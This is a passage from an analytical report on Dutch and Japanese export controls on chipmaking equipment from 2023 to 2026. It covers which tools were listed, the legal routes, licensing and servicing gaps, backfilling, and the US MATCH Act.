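In other respects Japan went well beyond preventing backfilling. It controlled etching, cleaning, annealing and inspection equipment, none of which was on the American list of October 2022. Nakagawa and colleagues describe the new items as mainly equipment in which Japanese industry has an advantage. One item covers wet etching that removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Chipmakers need this selectivity to make the newest transistors, where they remove the silicon-germanium between thin sheets of silicon and leave the sheets in place. Another covers machines that etch holes less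 than 100 nm wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, which are needed to make NAND memory with many layers. CSIS had written only that the deal "may have" covered a much broader set of equipment where the allies held real chokepoints, which proved correct for Japan.

### Electron-beam tools, resist tools and materials

CSIS had expected the allies to withhold advanced electron-beam and resist processing tools as well as scanners. Neither country added electron-beam lithography tools in 2023, but the more advanced ones were already on the Wassenaar list, so the new rules do not show whether the deal included them. The EU's version of the list covers electron-beam tools for making photomasks if the beam's spot is smaller than 65 nm and the pattern placement error is below 17 nm. Japan, as a Wassenaar member, had agreed to require export licenses for the same tools.

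The third item in Japan's rules covers equipment for coating, baking or developing resists, but only resists made for EUV machines. Japan left out the resist processing tools used with immersion scanners. CSIS had expected the deal to cover those tools, and Chinese factories were using them at the time. Without EUV scanners, few buyers in China could have used the tools Japan did control, so the restriction mattered more for any future Chinese attempt to build an EUV machine.

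Four other Japanese items apply only to EUV: pellicles, equipment for making them, equipment for coating masks, and equipment for inspecting masks and the blanks used to make them. With the resist tools, they make up 5 of the 23 items.

Materials were the part of the CSIS paper's suggestion that the two countries adopted least. Neither added photoresist, process gases or silicon wafers to its controls in 2023. The nearest thing to a material on either list was the EUV pellicle, which a factory has to replace from time to time. As with electron-beam tools, some resists were already controlled, since the Wassenaar list covers those designed for wavelengths below 193 nm, including EUV resist. Resist for ArF machines, which work at exactly 193 nm, would have mattered most to Chinese factories, but it stayed off both lists. The rules therefore left open the gap that SemiAnalysis had pointed out.

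### How the lists changed from 2024 to 2026

The Dutch amendment of September 2024 made some smaller changes besides the one to scanners. The entry for work-function metals had applied only to machines whose chemical source could run hotter than 45 °C, and the ministry widened the control by lowering that threshold to 30 °C. It also removed equipment for making EUV pellicles from the controls, without giving a reason.

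Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), published on 15 January 2025 and in force from 1 April, was a much larger extension that added 12 equipment entries. Seven were for deposition, including machines for molybdenum and ruthenium films and machines that grow tungsten selectively without a barrier layer. These entries brought the Dutch list closer to the American concern with metals and gave the backfilling claim support it had lacked in 2023.

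Two of the additions cover cleaning machines, and both closely match items that Japan had controlled since July 2023. One covers machines that remove polymer residue and copper oxide in a vacuum before the factory deposits copper. The other covers machines with several chambers or stations for the dry removal of oxides and contamination. The Dutch added these controls almost two years after Japan. If the January 2023 deal included such machines, the Netherlands was slow to carry it out, but the governments may just as easily have agreed on them later.

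The same order covered process-control tools, a field that American firms dominate. It applied to certain systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers, including some that use electron beams, and to certain tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm. The electron-beam inspection systems are different from the electron-beam lithography tools that CSIS had in mind.

Two additions concerned the use of scanners. One was equipment that raises the number of wafers a controlled scanner processes per hour by at least 1 percent. The other was software for computational lithography, which models how a pattern will print and adjusts the photomask to improve the result. Such software helps a factory print closer to a machine's physical limit, as Patel's calculations required. The entry covers software for DUV masks in general, including masks for the older dry ArF and KrF scanners,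 which the Dutch had left uncontrolled.

Also in January 2025, METI proposed additions to Japan's list. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) describes tighter restrictions on chips, materials, computer-aided design software, and equipment for testing and measuring chips. The inclusion of materials came nearly two years after CSIS suggested the deal might cover them, so it is weak evidence about the deal's original terms.

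In November 2025 part of the Dutch list became EU law. *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the European Commission had added items to the EU's common list that EU members had endorsed but the multilateral regimes could not agree on unanimously. A Dutch order, Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025), shows that scanners with a DCO of 1.50 nm or less, EUV pellicles and the three deposition entries from 2023 moved to the EU list. The Netherlands kept 13 equipment entries on its national list, including the scanners between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. The EU had therefore adopted the narrower Dutch controls of 2023 rather than the wider ones of 2024.

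The revision also incorporated a separate Dutch order on other advanced technologies. *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025), which summarizes the new EU codes, lists dry etching equipment and EUV masks among the order's entries. The Dutch had thus come to control some etching equipment, a field Japan had covered from the start.

The EU list changed again on 20 November 2026. The additions include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography and masks, and for cleaning single wafers, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by the customs software company AEB. The Netherlands had controlled some molybdenum and ruthenium deposition equipment since April 2025. Japan had listed certain single-wafer cleaning machines and EUV mask inspection equipment in 2023.

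## Legal basis, licensing and servicing under the two countries' rules

### The legal route

The Netherlands and Japan both introduced their controls without passing a new law, as Allen and Benson had expected. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, issued a ministerial order under Article 4 of a Dutch decree on strategic goods. According to the explanatory note in the Staatscourant, the decree relies on Article 9 of the EU regulation, which lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods on grounds of public security or human rights. CSIS had instead named Article 4 of the EU regulation as the legal basis.

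Article 4 of the EU regulation depends on the buyer's intended use, whereas Article 9 let officials list types of machine and require a licence for them, whoever the buyer was. CSIS did correctly predict the Dutch argument. The note justifies the order on the grounds that advanced chips can contribute to weapons systems, including weapons of mass destruction, much as American officials had justified the October 7 rules.

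Schreinemacher had announced this route in her 8 March letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She also planned to propose the same controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but thought agreement there was unlikely.

Japan had even less to change. Nakagawa and colleagues describe three layers of rules: an act of parliament requires export licences, a cabinet order names broad classes of goods, and a ministerial ordinance gives the technical details. The cabinet order already had a class for chipmaking equipment, so METI only had to amend the ordinance.

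CSIS had also hoped that other EU members would adopt the Dutch controls. Article 10 of the regulation allowed this, but Schreinemacher doubted they would do so soon. Few members had any such equipment to control, and no country had yet used the provision.

Part of the Dutch list became EU law in November 2025, but by a different route. The European Commission used its own power to amend the common list under Articles 17 and 18, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) explains. CSIS was therefore partly right about EU adoption, though adoption took more than two years. An EU listing also has limited force because national governments still decide licence applications and could approve every one, as CSIS pointed out in its March 2025 report on the allies' legal powers.

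That report also discusses the wish to bring in Germany, which in July 2024 added equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching to its national list. German officials told CSIS that they wanted to align with the American rules, but they were less willing to restrict components. Bloomberg had reported in March 2024 that Washington wanted Germany to stop shipments to China of optical parts made by Carl Zeiss, an ASML supplier, and that the German government was reluctant.

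### How the two governments explained the rules

Neither rule names China, and in April 2023 Schreinemacher called Dutch export policy "country-neutral". Neither government presented its rule as the result of a deal, though the Dutch came closer. Schreinemacher wrote that talks with international partners, whom she did not name, had also shown that extra controls were necessary.

The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023) reported that on 31 March Nishimura, the Japanese trade minister, said Japan had not coordinated the step with the United States, that it was not a ban, and that it applied to all regions. His denial of coordination is hard to take literally, because the Dutch and Japanese lists share technical limits and wording. He may have meant that Japan had made its own decision, and its list did go well beyond the American one.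 The denial is weak evidence against a deal, since a minister who had agreed to keep one quiet would have had reason to say the same.

The neutral wording also suited the legal framework. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document rules out controls directed at a particular state, and German officials told CSIS that they could single out a country only through sanctions. The wording did not placate China, whose foreign ministry spokeswoman condemned the Japanese announcement as an attempt to turn trade into a weapon.

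The Dutch appear to have had their own reasons for restricting exports, in addition to American pressure. CSIS cites an internal memo from October 2020 in which the Dutch defence ministry concluded that continued exports would make a NATO country more likely to one day face advanced weapons built with the technology. The memo also recorded an "emphatic appeal" from the United States to keep EUV machines out of China.

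### Who can get a licence

Allen and Benson thought that licensing would probably depend on who owned a Chinese factory and how advanced it was. The published rules make neither distinction. A Dutch exporter has to name the recipient, the end user and the final destination, and customs officers may ask for the contract and a statement of the intended use. Schreinemacher's letter promised a case-by-case decision based on three goals:

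- keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military ones;
- avoiding unwanted strategic dependence in the long term;
- preserving Dutch technological leadership.

Officials would consider the product, its possible uses, the end user and the country. They could therefore treat a Samsung factory in China more leniently than an SMIC factory, but no published criterion requires them to.

Japan's rules distinguish between countries. An exporter normally needs an individual licence for each shipment of a controlled item, but METI also grants bulk licences that cover many shipments. A general bulk licence covers less sensitive exports to trusted countries. A special general one reaches more countries, but the exporter must run a compliance programme. A specific bulk licence covers repeated sales to one customer with whom the exporter has a continuing business relationship. Nakagawa and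 colleagues set out which of them an exporter can use for the 23 new items:

| Destination | Equipment, and technology for using it | Technology for designing or making the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted countries, including the United States | General or special general | Specific |
| A second group of countries | Special general | Specific |
| A third group, including China | Specific | Specific |
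| North Korea and similar destinations | None | None |

A Japanese toolmaker with a long-standing Chinese customer could apply for a specific bulk licence. Without one, it would need approval for each sale. The published scheme does not depend on the customer's nationality or the generation of its chips. Trade ministry officials reportedly said that favoured partners such as South Korea and Taiwan could keep importing "without a license". The officials probably meant under bulk licences, because Nakagawa and colleagues write that the new items need a licence for every destination.

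The effect on China depends on how often officials refuse export licences. According to CSIS, American officials refuse them so regularly that the US licence requirement for advanced chips is in practice a ban. Japan apparently chose a softer policy. CSIS cites a July 2023 Reuters report that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial, and Nishimura had said that shipments would continue if the equipment was not for military use. This suggests that the two allies did not both promise to refuse nearly all Chinese applications.

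It is harder to tell whether the Netherlands applies a presumption of denial, because the government could have adopted one without publishing it, as CSIS had warned. Promising case-by-case review does not rule this out, since officials can examine each application and still refuse almost all exports to advanced Chinese factories. To detect such a policy, an outsider would need to know which applications were refused and why. Even a complete record of refusals would omit sales for which exporters never applied because they expected a refusal.

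Exports to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States also need a Dutch licence. The official estimate is 24 applications at first and 20 a year afterwards, but the explanatory note does not break these figures down by destination. The order also lets the minister withdraw a granted licence for reasons of foreign or security policy.

### What the American rules covered and the allied rules did not

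The allies would have needed an end-use control on advanced chipmaking to restrict sales of unlisted machines to advanced Chinese factories, as the October 7 rules do. Their existing end-use controls mainly cover weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. In 2023 Allen and Benson argued that the Dutch could treat advanced chips as covered by such controls, as the Americans had. Two years later, Allen and Isaac Goldston reported in the CSIS study of allied law that the allies did not regard making advanced chips as related to weapons of mass destruction.

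The allies also had no close equivalent of the American Entity List. The EU has no such list outside its sanctions, and Japan's list covers organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. By March 2025, no ally had publicly imposed controls of this kind on Chinese chipmakers.

Kevin Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of commerce, predicted much of this in February 2023 in testimony to a Senate committee, which CSIS quotes. He expected no allied controls on named end users, on the building of chipmaking equipment in China, or on Dutch and Japanese citizens who helped advanced Chinese factories. Allen and Benson wrote soon afterwards that the deal "may have" restricted consulting services. The allied rules do restrict the transfer of technology for listed machines, but Wolf's prediction was otherwise more accurate.

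Hideki Tomoshige's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published by CSIS, describes further gaps in Japanese law. A Japanese engineer who has moved abroad to work on chips needs no permission from METI, and parliament would have to amend the law to change that. American controls still apply when a machine is re-exported, but once METI has licensed an export to one country, Japanese law does not require a second licence to send the machine on to another. METI can ask the exporter to report such a move, but cannot punish an exporter who promises to do so and then does not. Japan also does not screen outward investment in chipmaking on security grounds.

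Firms can avoid an export control that covers only goods leaving the country by making those goods abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for some chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese firms then legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites.

Servicing is probably the most important gap for lithography, because scanners already in China need it to keep running. The United States bans unlicensed servicing in advanced Chinese factories, but the Dutch order has no equivalent rule. It does control specially designed parts, software and technology for the listed scanners. Many repairs depend on these, so the Dutch government can restrict servicing only indirectly, by controlling their export.

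CSIS reported in 2025 that the Dutch government had "allegedly" declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply parts for its machines in China. Some servicing continued either way, since American legislators were still trying to stop it in 2026.

### Whether allied firms replaced American ones

CSIS stated as fact that the deal would prevent backfilling. The available sales figures are too broad to show whether it did.

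China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose about 72 percent, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data that CSIS cites. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS interprets the rise as stockpiling, which is plausible because neither ally's rule was in force for most of June and July 2023. The total also includes scanners. American firms do not sell comparable machines, so a Dutch scanner sold to China does not replace an American one, even if it helps the buyer.

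For the same reason, ASML's revenue from China is a poor measure of backfilling. China accounted for nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

Japanese sales are more relevant because firms such as Tokyo Electron compete directly with American makers of etching and deposition tools. According to CSIS, China took around half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024, up from the third that a reporter mentioned to Nishimura in February 2023. Backfilling could explain part of the increase, but so could heavy Chinese spending on factories for older chips, which the October 7 rules deliberately allowed. Distinguishing between them would require comparing American and Japanese sales of the same kinds of tool to the same factories.

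### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. In Senator Pete Ricketts' press release, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), its Senate sponsors argued that American controls were stricter than allied ones and that allied companies were therefore "backfilling U.S. tools", but they gave no sales figures. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supported the bill, noted in the same release that chipmaking equipment was the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese one and the third largest American one, so American firms were evidently still selling a great deal there too.

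The first draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would have closed most of the gaps. It covered all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", without the accuracy test in the Dutch rule. Licences for the most important tools would normally be refused anywhere in China, except for existing factories whose owners were based outside China and the other countries of concern. For advanced Chinese factories, and for all factories of SMIC, Huawei and several other companies, the ban would extend to servicing and ordinary equipment. The draft's definition of servicing included remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

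The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and American officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. After that, the United States would have to apply its own controls to the allies' machines, either through the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American components in them. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Washington used to move first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, but Congress now thought they had had long enough.

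In 2023, CSIS thought the allies had probably already promised some of these measures, including setting the control threshold at immersion lithography, refusing licences by default and treating foreign-owned factories more leniently. The bill is good evidence that American legislators did not think the allies were doing enough of this by 2026, but much weaker evidence about the deal itself. The allies may never have made these promises, or may have kept only some of them, and Congress may want more than the Biden administration asked for.

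Supporters of the bill particularly emphasized servicing. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argued that DUV machines need constant servicing by their manufacturers, so ending it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Legislators soon narrowed the bill, but the version Karen Freifeld of Reuters saw in mid-April still restricted ASML's immersion machines throughout China.

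The Dutch government objected mainly to the reach of American law. On 18 November Stanciuc quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" and said each country should set its own export rules. Parliament backed the government and ASML, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026). Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten then called the MATCH Act "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Donald Trump at the December G20 summit in Miami. The cabinet also took its campaign against the bill to Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*.

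IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk, which gave the company a commercial reason to object. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limits on sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. Allen and Benson had expected China to need decades to develop such tools alone.

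By July, Senate leaders were planning to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a House committee had already advanced a version of the act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill and neither chamber had voted on it. Faisal also reported, without naming a source, that negotiators had softened the servicing provision from an outright ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China.
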